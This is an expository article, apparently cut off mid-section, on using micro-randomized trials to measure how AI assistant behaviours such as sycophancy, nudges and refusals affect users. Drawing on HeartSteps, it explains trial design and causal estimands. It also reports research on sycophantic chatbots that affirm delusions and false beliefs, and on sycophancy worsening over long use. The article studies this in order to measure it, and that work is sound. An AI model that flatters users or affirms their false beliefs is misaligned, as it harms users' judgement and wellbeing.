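# Micro-randomized trials for measuring how AI assistant behaviour affects users

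## What a micro-randomized trial is and why it might suit AI assistants

In a micro-randomized trial (MRT), researchers randomly assign each participant to a treatment option many times and measure what happens shortly after each assignment. One person may be randomized hundreds of times in a few weeks. Health researchers and statisticians developed the design in the mid-2010s for smartphone apps that prompt people to change a habit, such as sitting too much or smoking. The same design might show how the behaviour of AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, affects their users.

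For example, a user tells an assistant one evening about a quarrel with their sister, and the assistant agrees that the sister behaved badly. Does that agreement change how the user feels the next day, or whether they call her?

If the company that runs the assistant used its stored conversations to compare evenings when the assistant agreed and evenings when it pushed back, the results would be misleading, because the user's state affects both the reply and the outcome. Someone who has had an awful day writes differently, draws more soothing replies, and will probably feel low the next morning whatever the assistant wrote.

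An invented example shows how far off the answer can be. Suppose half of a user's evenings are bad, and the assistant agrees with the user on 80% of the bad evenings and 40% of the good ones. Mood the next day averages 4 out of 10 after a bad evening and 7 after a good one, whether or not the assistant agreed. In the logs, two thirds of the evenings with agreement are bad, so mood the next day averages 5. Only a quarter of the evenings without agreement are bad, so mood after those averages 6.25. An analyst comparing these averages would conclude that agreement lowers mood by more than a point, when the true effect is zero. Adjusting for the user's state would remove the error if the logs recorded that state, but they contain only what the user chose to type.

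Suppose instead that a random number decides each evening whether the assistant agrees. Good and bad evenings are then split equally between agreement and disagreement, so mood averages 5.5 in both cases and the false effect disappears. Randomizing each user once, at sign-up, would not solve this problem. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015) point out in *Micro-Randomized Trials* that what a participant receives in an ordinary trial can vary from day to day without being randomized, and the randomization at the start does not protect against confounding in that variation.

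### HeartSteps

Klasnja and colleagues wanted to build what health researchers call a just-in-time adaptive intervention, an app with explicit rules for when to prompt a person and with what. To write rules for timing, they needed to know when a prompt helps, so they proposed randomizing the prompt every time the app could send one. An ordinary trial shows only whether the whole package works on average, and a factorial experiment, which switches several components on or off independently, shows only which components work. Their example was HeartSteps, an app that encourages sedentary adults to walk.

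HeartSteps paired an Android phone with a wristband that counted steps minute by minute. Five times a day for 42 days, or 210 times per person, the app randomly chose whether to send an activity suggestion. It suggested a short walk with probability 0.3, suggested getting up and moving for a minute or two with probability 0.3, and sent nothing with probability 0.4 (Yu and Qian, 2024, *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*). The researchers then counted the participant's steps over the next 30 minutes. Each evening, a separate random draw determined whether the app would ask the participant to plan the next day's activity, and the outcome was the next day's steps. Because the two draws were independent, one trial could test both the suggestions and the planning.

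Klasnja and colleagues tested the suggestions on 44 adults and reported the results in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019). Averaged over the six weeks and both kinds of suggestion, sending one raised the step count in the following half hour by 14%, or 35 steps on top of an average of 253. The p-value was .06, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. Walking suggestions raised the count by 24%, or 59 steps (p = .02). Suggestions to get up and move about had no detectable effect.

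The average hides how much the effect changed during the study. At the start, a suggestion of either kind raised the step count by 66%, or 167 steps, and a walking suggestion more than doubled it, adding 271 steps. Qian and colleagues reanalysed the data in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) and estimated that the effect fell from 66% on the first day to 16% midway through. In *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), Seewald, Smith and colleagues report that the effect of the walking suggestions was no longer detectable by day 29, and they suspect that people had got used to them. A one-week trial of HeartSteps would have shown a large effect, and a trial that started counting in week five might well have shown none. Anyone who tests a new style of reply in a chat assistant for only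 a few days runs the same risk, because users may tire of a behaviour they liked at first or come to like one that annoyed them.

The trial was small but had enough statistical power for its main question. Seewald and colleagues report that 37 people completed it, and that 32 would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting a standardized effect size (a difference in means divided by the standard deviation of the outcome) of 0.1, which is small by the usual conventions. So few people are enough because the analysis compares each participant with the same participant at other moments, as well as with other people. Needing so few people is a large part of the design's appeal for studying assistants. A regular user may send an assistant dozens of messages in a week, the software that writes the replies can also do the randomization, and any single reply is likely to have only a slight effect.

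### The vocabulary, in a walking app and in a chat

A *decision point* is a moment when the system may deliver a treatment and can randomize. HeartSteps had five a day, at times the participants chose, roughly the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. In a chat, the natural choice is the moment after the user's message arrives and before the assistant replies. Researchers could also use the start of a conversation if they wanted one treatment to last the whole conversation.

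A micro-randomized trial randomizes people only at decision points when they are *available*, meaning that it is feasible, safe and sensible to randomize them at that moment. HeartSteps sent nothing to people who were driving, for safety, or to people already walking, for whom a suggestion to walk would make no sense. Participants could also switch the suggestions off for up to 12 hours. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, likewise exclude moments when treatment would be unethical, senseless or unwanted. Yu and Qian count 6,137 available decision points out of 7,629 in the HeartSteps data, about 80%. In a chat, a user whose message hints at suicide would be unavailable, and the assistant would give its ordinary careful reply without randomization. The trial would therefore yield no estimate for such moments, which may be the ones people worry about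 most.

Availability can also change during a trial. Klasnja and colleagues note that a participant for whom HeartSteps works will increasingly be out walking at decision points, while an annoyed participant will keep the app on snooze. The effect in week six therefore applies to a different set of moments than the effect in week one. An assistant's users can also start talking to it more, less, or about different things.

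The *randomization probability* is the known chance that the system assigns a given treatment at a decision point. In HeartSteps, the probability of a suggestion of any kind was 0.6, so a participant who was always available would get three a day on average. A probability of 0.5 gives the most statistical power, but Klasnja and colleagues recommend a lower one for treatments that burden people, and they originally planned to use 0.4 for HeartSteps. In a chat trial, the assistant might have a 0.5 probability of being instructed to challenge the user's account where the facts allow. Seewald and colleagues advise storing the probability, the result of the draw and its time at every decision point, since all three are needed for the analysis.

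The *proximal outcome* is what researchers measure soon after a decision point. In HeartSteps it was the 30-minute step count. For an assistant, it could be the user's mood an hour after the conversation, or a decision, such as whether the user made the phone call. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support*, a review of trial designs, lists mood over the next hour as a typical choice. Choosing the window takes some guesswork. The 2015 plan for HeartSteps set it at 60 minutes. Yu and Qian later analysed the step counts minute by minute and found that people began to respond about 10 minutes after a suggestion and that the response tapered off at around 40 minutes. The 30-minute count therefore included ten minutes with little response and missed the end of the response. Nobody has comparable data for deciding how long after an assistant's flattering reply to measure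 its effect.

The *distal outcome* is what the trial measures at the end or long after, and it is usually what people care about. HeartSteps aimed to get sedentary adults to 150 minutes of moderate activity a week and keep them there. For an assistant, the distal outcome might be loneliness after three months, or whether the user's judgement about money has improved or worsened. In HeartSteps the proximal and distal outcomes were closely related, since both were steps counted over different periods. Mood an hour after a chat is a different thing from loneliness months later, and a reply that makes someone feel better tonight could leave them worse off if repeated a hundred times. Klasnja and colleagues say that in such cases researchers need a theory of how the proximal outcome produces the distal one, and then have to test or defend it. This link is probably the weakest part of the case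 for applying the design to assistants.

Finally, a *moderator* is a feature of the person or the moment that the size of an effect depends on. Yu and Qian found that HeartSteps participants responded more on weekdays and when they had recently been sitting still. The researchers also recorded whether each participant was at home, at work or elsewhere. In a chat trial, moderators might include the hour, the topic, how distressed the message sounds, or how heavily the person has used the assistant that week. Agreeing with a user about a quarrel at midnight may well have the opposite effect to agreeing about a tax return at noon, and averaging the two would hide both effects. Researchers have to record a moderator at every decision point, whichever treatment the draw assigns, and before the treatment can influence it.

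An MRT estimates the average effect of one treatment rather than another at a decision point, with earlier treatments assigned as they were in the trial. Statisticians call this the causal excursion effect.

### How it differs from other trials

Most experiments on people or software randomize far less often. In a parallel-group trial, each participant stays in one condition throughout. In a crossover trial, each participant receives every condition in random order; O'Sullivan, Oppezzo and colleagues use one to evaluate personalized coaching texts in the heart-health app My Heart Counts. A company's A/B test is usually a parallel-group trial run inside a product, with a business metric as the outcome. A sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) re-randomizes people at a few stages, often based on how they responded to the previous stage.

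| Design | Unit of randomization | How often | Question, put to an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel-group trial | The person | Once, at the start | Are people better off after three months with version A than after three months with version B? |
| Crossover trial | The order of a person's conditions | Once; the person then switches on a schedule | Does the same person do better in weeks with A than in weeks with B? |
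| Company A/B test | Usually the account | Usually once per test | Does A bring people back more often than B? |
| SMART | The person, at each stage | A few times | If A has not helped someone after a month, what should come next? |
| Micro-randomized trial | The decision point within a person | Up to hundreds or thousands of times | What does this kind of reply do in the next hours, and at which moments? |

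The protocol *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* illustrates the contrast between the first row and the last. It describes a trial with three kinds of meal-logging reminder: one framed around losing an incentive, one about the user's recent consistency, and a neutral one. A parallel-group trial would give each person the same kind throughout. The MRT randomizes the reminder again at every mealtime, so one person may receive all three, and the outcome is whether they log a meal within two hours. The trial can show which reminder works best over those two hours, but it is less useful for learning how a year of loss-framed reminders affects someone's relationship with food.

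The review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* makes the same distinction, with distal outcomes for the ordinary trial and proximal ones for the MRT, and treats the two as complements. Some researchers run both. The protocol for a chronic-pain version of the mental-health app Wysa, *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, begins with a four-week, two-arm trial of the app with and without its adaptive prompts. One purpose is to learn how often the conditions for a prompt arise. The researchers then use those counts to set the initial randomization probabilities for a 12-week MRT. A team working on a chat assistant could likewise hardly know in advance how often users say something that a flatterer would agree with and an honest friend would not.

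### Sycophancy, nudges and refusals

Three assistant behaviours come up repeatedly below. One is *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm or flatter the user more than the case warrants. Agreeing that the sister behaved badly is sycophantic only if the user's own account gives reason to doubt it, so agreement and sycophancy are different treatments.

A *nudge* is a way of presenting choices that makes one more likely to be chosen while leaving the others open. An assistant nudges when it lists one option first, or ends a late-night conversation by suggesting that the user go to sleep. Of the three behaviours, nudging is the most similar to a HeartSteps suggestion.

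A *refusal* is a reply in which the assistant declines all or part of what the user asked for. It may include an explanation or an offer of something else. Refusals are difficult to study with this design because, as Klasnja and colleagues noted in 2015, it does not suit treatments for very rare events. Their example was preventing manic episodes, which few participants would have during a study and hardly any would have repeatedly. A user who gets two refusals in a month supplies only two decision points, so the trial loses most of the efficiency it gains from randomizing each person many times.

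### Where an assistant differs from a push notification

HeartSteps sent suggestions that users hadn't asked for, whereas with an assistant the user starts the exchange. The 2015 paper restricts the design to "push" treatments, which the system sends, and excludes "pull" treatments, which people fetch for themselves. Read literally, that would rule out assistants. Qian and colleagues allow a user's request to serve as a decision point, which seems the better view for a chat. The assistant is going to reply anyway, so the trial can randomize how it replies without adding interruptions. But the user now decides when decision points occur and how many there are, and earlier replies may influence that decision.

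The treatment is also free text. HeartSteps suggestions varied too, with the weather, place and time of day, and Qian and colleagues treat the full set of suggestions as one compound treatment and estimate its average effect. But every HeartSteps message suggested one of two short bouts of movement, whereas a language model writes a new reply to each user message. An instruction to agree less may also make replies longer, cooler in tone or more hedged, and the estimated effect of disagreement would then include the effects of those other changes.

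Carryover is the effect of an earlier treatment on later outcomes. In HeartSteps, a suggestion disappeared from the lock screen after at most 30 minutes, but the participant could still remember it. Klasnja and colleagues imagine someone who ignores a suggestion to walk to a salad bar and then goes there the next day without a reminder. Carryover happens with AI assistants too, but an assistant's reply also stays in the text that the model processes before it writes the next one, and some assistants keep notes from one conversation to another. If the assistant sided with the user against their sister on Monday, that reply may still be part of the model's input on Tuesday, when the assistant is randomly assigned to push back.

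## Choosing which effect to estimate: a message, a conversation or a lasting policy

"The effect of sycophancy" can mean at least four different quantities, and researchers have to choose one before they design the rest of the trial. For the user who has quarrelled with their sister, a trial could measure the effect of the assistant siding with the user in a single reply. It could also measure the effect of instructing the assistant to affirm the user throughout a conversation, or of keeping that instruction in place for three months. Or researchers may want to know the effect of the affirmation itself, however it came about, such as whether a user who received twelve affirming remarks is worse off than if they had received two.

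The effects of a message, a conversation and a lasting policy can differ even in sign. One kind remark may comfort a user who has quarrelled with someone, an evening of such remarks may harden the quarrel, and after three months the user may find them hollow. These effects also need different units of randomization. No unit exists for randomizing the amount of affirmation a user receives, because the user's own messages help determine it.

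### History, policy and realized conversation

*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) offers a framework for distinguishing these quantities. Fresh and Shin write for political scientists who use chatbots as experimental treatments, but the framework doesn't depend on anything specific to politics.

The *history* before an assistant message is everything both sides have written so far. A *policy* is the rule that turns a history into the next message. It includes the model's training, its sampling settings and the developer's standing instructions. A language model's output is partly random, so the same policy can produce different messages from the same history. The *realized conversation* is the transcript that the policy and the user actually produce together.

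The researcher controls only the assigned policy, for example which of two sets of instructions the assistant follows with a given user. After that, each reply from the user changes the history, which shapes both the assistant's next message and what the user writes after it.

In Fresh and Shin's invented example, a researcher randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot to test whether uncivil political talk changes their opinion of democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil chatbot, which opens both conversations in the same way. The therapist calms things down, and the transcript ends up fairly polite. The troll answers with an insult, and the exchange escalates.

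Because the researcher assigned the chatbots at random, therapists and trolls should be about equally common in both groups, so the difference between the groups is the causal effect of getting the uncivil chatbot. Fresh and Shin liken it to an intent-to-treat effect, the effect of prescribing a drug whether or not patients take it. It isn't the effect of having an uncivil conversation, since the therapist's conversation was hardly uncivil. Sorting the transcripts by how uncivil they turned out would mean comparing trolls with therapists, and the two probably held different opinions of democracy before the conversation.

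Affirmation raises the same problem. A user who goes over the quarrel for an hour and gets a dozen affirming replies may feel worse the next morning because of the replies, or because of the state of mind that prompted them.

Fresh and Shin call the amount received a dosage, and they show that counting affirming turns does not remove this confounding. To avoid it, the analyst can use the random assignment as an *instrument*, a source of variation in dosage that is unrelated to the user's character. This estimates the effect of affirmation only for users whose conversations the instruction changed. The method assumes that the instruction does not reduce affirmation for any user and that it affects users only through the amount of affirmation. The second assumption is hard to believe for a chat assistant, because an instruction to affirm will probably change more than the amount of affirmation.

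The effect of a policy is much easier to estimate. If researchers randomize users between two policies, the difference in outcomes is the effect of deploying one instead of the other. Fresh and Shin add that the policy must stay stable and must not depend on other people's conversations. Retraining the assistant on user feedback halfway through the trial would violate these conditions. A policy effect is an average over very different conversations, so researchers learn little from it about why a policy helps or harms.

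### Randomizing at a single turn

To better isolate the effect of a message, Fresh and Shin propose randomizing within the conversation. At a chosen turn, the system leaves the history unchanged and draws the next message at random, with probabilities the researcher has set. The user's character has shaped the conversation up to that point, but it cannot influence the draw. Among conversations with the same history, any systematic difference in what follows is therefore due to the message.

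The effect of a message includes everything that happens because of it. If an affirming reply leads the user to complain for another twenty minutes, those twenty minutes are part of the reply's effect.

Fresh and Shin call the result a *local* message effect because it applies only to the histories at which the researcher randomized. A trial that randomizes only when users describe a conflict with someone gives no estimate for replies to a business plan. In an MRT, restricting randomization to available decision points limits the result in the same way. Fresh and Shin relate their proposal to the SMART, but a design with many randomized turns per person and an outcome measured soon after each is an MRT.

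Hardly any two long chats share the same text, so an analyst who tried to estimate the effect of a message after each exact history would have one conversation per history and nothing to compare it with. Fresh and Shin therefore summarise the history by a few features, such as its tone, topic or emotional intensity, and ask how the effect varies between kinds of conversation. They imagine an uncivil message that does much harm in a polite conversation, a little in a moderately polite one and almost none in a hostile one. The average effect depends on how common each kind of conversation is, so it can differ between two populations even if the message has the same effect in both for any given kind of conversation.

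They also warn that a summary may leave out traits of the user that influence both the message and the outcome. This is a serious problem when analysing ordinary chat logs, but much less so in a trial with known randomization probabilities, where a user's traits can affect the randomization only in ways the researchers built in. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues, 2016) shows that such a trial identifies the average effect given any chosen set of features, however small, as long as the analysis accounts for the probabilities.

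Randomizing the turn doesn't separate affirmation from other features of a reply, such as length or tone. The same words can also mean different things depending on the earlier conversation. In Fresh and Shin's example, a chatbot that writes "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange but patronizing after a series of dismissive replies. How well a trial can isolate affirmation depends largely on how researchers produce the replies.

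### The causal excursion effect

For treatments that recur in this way, researchers who run MRTs usually estimate the causal excursion effect. Qian and colleagues gave it that name in *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019), building on the definition by Boruvka and colleagues.

The definition uses *potential outcomes*, which here are the user's two possible moods tomorrow: Y(1) if the assistant affirms at tonight's decision point and Y(0) if it does not. The effect of affirming this user tonight is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both moods, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average difference.

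Repetition complicates this, because tomorrow's mood may depend on every earlier reply as well as tonight's. With two options at each decision point, ten decision points allow 1,024 different treatment sequences, each with its own potential outcome. The causal excursion effect leaves the past as the trial's random draws made it and varies only the present:

β(t, s) = E[ Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ(Āₜ₋₁) = 1, Sₜ(Āₜ₋₁) = s ]

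- **t** is the number of the decision point. It can count turns, if each reply is a treatment, or conversations, if the treatment is an instruction that lasts a whole conversation.
- **Āₜ₋₁** is the sequence of all treatments before t, where each treatment A is 1 for affirming and 0 for the comparison. The bar marks a sequence, not an average.
- **Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1)** is the proximal outcome that would follow if a user with that past received an affirming reply now. **Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0)** is the outcome if the same user received the comparison reply.
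- The **vertical bar** restricts the average to the moments described after it.
- **Iₜ(Āₜ₋₁) = 1** means that the user is available at t. Past treatment appears in the brackets because it can affect availability.
- **Sₜ(Āₜ₋₁) = s** means that the chosen moderators have the value s, for example "after midnight". Past treatment can affect these too. Researchers who want one overall average leave S out.
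- **E** is the average over users and over everything that S leaves out, including past treatments.
- **β(t, s)** is the resulting effect, for instance 0.3 points of mood.

The "excursion" is a departure from the trial's random treatment schedule. The trial follows that schedule until just before t, and the formula then compares two departures from it at t, affirming and not affirming.

HeartSteps compared sending a message with sending nothing. An assistant has to reply, so researchers must decide whether treatment 0 is a neutral reply, a challenge or whatever the assistant would ordinarily have written, or include several of these. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) defines the effect for any number of options, each compared with a reference option. For yes-or-no outcomes, the effect is the logarithm of the ratio of the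 two probabilities. If 40% of users phone their sister after a neutral reply and 30% after an affirming one, the ratio is 0.75 and the effect is log 0.75, or about −0.29. At least one trial of an AI system, *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), already uses a causal excursion effect for several options.

### Why the answer depends on how often the trial affirms

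The formula averages over past treatment as the trial assigned it, so the effect can change when the randomization probability changes. Boruvka and colleagues note that this is unusual in causal inference, where the quantity of interest doesn't normally depend on how treatments were distributed in the data. They advise researchers to always report that distribution along with the effect.

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* compares a schedule that treats people every other day, on average, with one that treats them four times a day. People on the heavier schedule may tire of the treatments and disengage, so another treatment would have almost no effect on them but would still work for people on the lighter schedule. In HeartSteps, the effect of the suggestions faded over the six weeks, but Liao and colleagues had thought before the trial that it might rise at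 first, as participants practised the suggested activities.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a user's mood after a conversation is 5 out of 10 if the assistant does not affirm. Affirmation adds 1 point if none of the previous four conversations was affirming, and 0.3 points less for each one that was. After four affirming conversations, a fifth therefore lowers mood by 0.2 points. If the trial affirms with probability p, on average 4p of the previous four conversations are affirming, so the causal excursion effect is 1 − 1.2p points.

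| Probability of affirming | Affirming conversations among the last four, on average | Causal excursion effect | Average mood over all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never) | 0 | No comparison possible | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | +0.7 | 5.175 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +0.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.1 | 5.075 |
| 1 (always) | 4 | No comparison possible | 4.8 |

Three teams could run this trial on the same kind of users and correctly report effects of +0.7, +0.4 and +0.1. All three would find that an affirming conversation raises mood, yet an assistant that always affirms leaves its users' mood 0.2 points lower than one that never does. Lin and Qian state that the causal excursion effect does not compare treating at all times with never treating.

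They do recommend using it to judge whether a treatment should come more or less often than it did in the trial, but carryover can make that judgement wrong. In the example, the effect at a probability of 0.5 is +0.4, which suggests affirming more often. But an extra affirming conversation also takes 0.3 points off each affirming conversation among the next four. On average there are two of those, so the user gains 0.4 points but loses 0.6, a net loss of 0.2.

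Researchers can look for such delayed harm by estimating what Boruvka and colleagues call *lagged effects*, the effects of a treatment on outcomes several decision points later. Under their definition, the treatments in between follow the trial's randomization schedule. In the example, where the probability of affirmation is 0.5, affirming tonight lowers mood after each of the next four conversations by an average of 0.15. Lin and Qian's definition, for outcomes measured over several decision points, sets every treatment after tonight's to zero. It would give a later effect of zero in the example, because tonight's affirmation does harm only by making later affirmation work less well. A team that expects users to tire of a behaviour should therefore estimate its effects with later treatments left random.

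It also helps to record how many recent conversations were affirming and to use that number as a moderator. In the example, the effect is then +1 after no affirming conversations and −0.2 after four, whatever the randomization probability. But there will be little data on long runs of affirming conversations. If the probability is 0.5, one decision point in 16 follows four in a row, and if it is 0.25, only one in 256 does. Real users may also remember more than their last four conversations.

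*Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) defends estimating an effect that depends on the trial's schedule. It argues that a good MRT's probabilities already reflect burden and feasibility, so a workable final schedule will be close to the trial's and the estimate will roughly hold in practice. This is persuasive for an app that sends two or three prompts a day. For an assistant, it holds only if the assistant affirms users about as often in the trial as it will in the finished product. If the product affirms users in nine out of ten conversations about quarrels, an estimate from a trial with affirmation in five out of ten may be wrong for the product.

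### From single replies to a lasting policy

An MRT might be able to estimate the effect of a lasting policy from users who happened to draw the same treatment many times in a row. Guo, Richardson and Robins (2021), in *Discussion of 'Estimating time-varying causal excursion effect in mobile health'*, point to a precedent in epidemiology. Researchers who study hormone therapy and breast cancer can treat medical records as a series of trials, with a new one starting each year. They can estimate the effect of taking hormones for a year and then stopping, compared with taking none, which resembles the effect of an excursion. They can also compare continuous hormone therapy with none, which resembles the effect of a lasting policy.

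The same comparison is possible in an MRT, but only over short periods. If the probability of affirmation is 0.5 in each conversation, a user has a one-in-eight chance of receiving it in three given conversations in a row, and about a one-in-a-million chance for twenty. Guo and colleagues also explain that if a trial withholds treatment at unavailable moments, researchers cannot use its data to estimate the effect of uninterrupted treatment without adding assumptions.

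For a policy that lasts weeks, then, researchers need to randomize each user once. They can combine this with repeated randomization, as in BariFit, a 120-day trial of text-message support for people who had had weight-loss surgery. The researchers randomized each participant once to test whether having an occasional rest day from daily step goals made people walk more over the whole study. They also randomized activity suggestions like those in HeartSteps five times a day to test whether the suggestions worked.

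A trial could randomize each user once to an affirmation probability of 0.25 or 0.75, and then use that probability to randomize whether the assistant affirms in each conversation. For the invented users above, the effect of an affirming conversation would be +0.7 at the lower probability and +0.1 at the higher one. Users assigned the higher probability would also have an average mood 0.1 points lower. Only a large trial would detect such a small difference between groups of users.

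### Matching the question to the unit of randomization

Fresh and Shin advise researchers to choose which causal quantity to estimate before they design the study. The choice depends on who wants the estimate. A developer has to decide how the assistant should reply, a regulator has to judge a product as people actually use it, and a psychologist may be interested in affirmation itself, whatever product it comes from.

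| Who asks | Question | Quantity | Unit of randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | At this point in a chat, should the assistant side with the user or challenge them? | Causal excursion effect of one reply, by kind of conversation | The turn |
| Developer | Does a supportive mode help if it is on for one conversation? | Causal excursion effect of an instruction that lasts one conversation | The conversation |
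| Regulator | Are people worse off after three months with this assistant than with a less affirming version? | Effect of a standing policy | The user, once |
| Psychologist | Does affirmation change how people judge their own part in a quarrel? | Effect of one feature of a reply | The turn, with replies that differ in affirmation and as little else as possible |
| Psychologist | Do people become lonelier the more affirmation they receive? | Effect of the amount received | None directly; the user, once, to a high or low rate of affirmation, with that assignment as an instrument |

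## Turning sycophancy, nudges and refusals into treatments that can be randomized

To randomize an assistant's behaviour, researchers need a language model to write an affirming reply, a nudge or a particular kind of refusal in response to messages nobody has seen in advance. They also need evidence that the model did so and that little else about the reply changed.

### Five ways to change a reply on command

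The easiest method is to edit the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. De la Rosa and Madisetti told eight models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user, and ran 1,280 conversations with simulated users who held delusions. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean account of research on agreeable chatbots, reports that replies affirming the delusion became 73.8% rarer, or 77% rarer if the model also had to check its reply first. Neither instruction eliminated these replies, and a prompt controls the dose only coarsely, since no wording reliably produces half as much affirmation. A wording that works on one model may also do little to another.

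Prompts can become less effective in long conversations. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone uses a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. An assistant with neutral instructions may therefore drift towards affirmation by the twentieth turn, and users can also ask it to be more supportive. Researchers can reinforce a prompt with an invented example. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4o challenge its users by inserting a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

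The system can also generate several drafts, score each for affirmation with a second model, and send the one that fits the treatment. With eight drafts, researchers could roughly control the level of affirmation by sending the most affirming, the fourth most affirming or the least affirming. But they can choose only from what the model would write anyway. If all eight drafts take the user's side, none of them is neutral, and that may happen more often late in a conversation. Choosing drafts by affirmation also selects for any trait that tends to accompany it. If affirming drafts are longer, for example, the trial will also compare long replies with short ones.

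*Rewriting* changes a finished draft. Ibrahim and colleagues needed it for their neutral assistant because a model given no instructions about agreement still tends to agree. One call to the model produced a reply, and a second removed any validating or affirming language. Rewriting can work sentence by sentence, so it gives finer control than a prompt, and the system can repeat it at every turn. But the extra call takes time and may make the prose blander. The sycophantic assistant in these experiments wrote its replies in one pass, so the two conditions also differed in whether a model had edited the text. A team could avoid that difference by producing two rewrites of the same draft, one that adds affirmation and one that removes it.

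A *separately trained model* has the behaviour built in, so the behaviour depends less on an instruction at the top of a long chat. But each new dose requires more training, which can change more than researchers intend. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that models trained for warmth made more mistakes and agreed more often with false beliefs. A trial comparing such a model with the original would measure the combined effect of warmth and error.

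*Steering vectors* come closest to letting researchers set the strength of a behaviour directly. A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Adding a multiple of that direction pushes the output towards a trait. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, built a vector for relationship-seeking behaviour and used it at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and sociable). In a calibration study with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose linearly with the strength, and the text stayed coherent. Kirk and colleagues consider the method more reliable than a prompt and harder for participants to override. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial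 assistants. Their vector also changes several traits at once, including humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience.

Rewriting one draft into two versions looks like the best choice for a trial that randomizes single replies. The versions can share the same facts and advice. Both exist before the random draw, so researchers can store both and measure how they differ at every decision point. A treatment that lasts a conversation or three months is easier to run with a prompt or, if the team has the model's weights, a steering vector.

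### Sycophancy: affirmation, agreement and warmth

Suppose the quarrel with the sister began when she refused to take antibiotics for a cold. The assistant could tell the user they were right to shout at her, agree with their false belief that antibiotics cure colds, or answer kindly without taking a side. Complaints about sycophancy often don't distinguish these behaviours, but their effects may differ, so a trial should be able to vary one without the others.

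Agreement with false claims is the easiest form of sycophancy to measure because researchers can check the correct answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher gave models the same questions with and without a sentence in which the user stated a wrong answer. Subtracting the error rate without that sentence from the error rate with it removes the errors a model makes regardless of the user's belief. The difference measures how often the user's belief turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

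There is no answer key for whether the user should have shouted. Ibrahim and colleagues defined sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning, and did not judge case by case whether the user deserved it. In their longest study, they made undeserved affirmation likely by having participants discuss questionable things they had done or were considering, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Researchers running an MRT with an assistant's ordinary users can't choose the topics, so they need a rule for deciding, before each randomization, whether the user's own account gives reason to doubt what the user did or plans to do.

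An experiment can vary an assistant's tone while keeping its position fixed. In *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments, with 1,035 participants in total, in which chatbots with different communication styles all argued against participants' most polarized political views. Those views became less polarized in both experiments, so people can evidently move towards the position of a chatbot that disagrees with them.

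*Managing Anger* (2026), a working paper by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih, varied sympathy instead. Its 1,208 participants recalled an event at work that had made them angry, and a chat partner helped them see it differently, with or without validating their feelings. People whose chatbot acknowledged their feelings reported less anger, according to UCLA Anderson Review. An assistant can tell someone that their anger is understandable without saying that an angry email they wrote was justified. If a neutral reply leaves out both, it will probably seem cold, and the trial will then overestimate the effect of affirming the email.

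Affirming replies may also supply arguments. Rathje and colleagues had people discuss politics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* explains that in the third experiment, some of the chatbots provided facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's attitudes became, while validation accounted for the effect on enjoyment. If a trial let its affirming assistant add supporting facts, researchers could therefore attribute changes in decisions to sycophancy when the facts caused most of them.

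Researchers can distinguish the effects of such components by randomizing each one separately, as HeartSteps did with its suggestions and evening planning. One random draw could determine whether the reply affirms what the user did, and another whether its tone is warm or plain.

### Nudges

A nudge is easier to produce than sycophancy because the system can add a fixed sentence to the end of a reply and leave the rest unchanged. It doesn't need a language model to add "You've been writing for two hours, so this might be a good moment for a break", "Is there a friend you could ask about this?" or "How would your sister describe what happened?" The comparison is the same reply without its last sentence, which is a cleaner contrast than any available for sycophancy.

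Nobody appears to have published a randomized field test of a chat assistant that reminds users to take breaks or suggests they consult other people. The most informative recent field experiment on nudges written by a language model concerns energy use. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 233 students in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing to one of three kinds of message, which a chatbot sent weekly for five weeks. One group received a link to a text report on their electricity and hot-water use, and another received the report as a picture. The third received the picture plus personalized suggestions from a language model, with an everyday scenario and an estimate of the savings.

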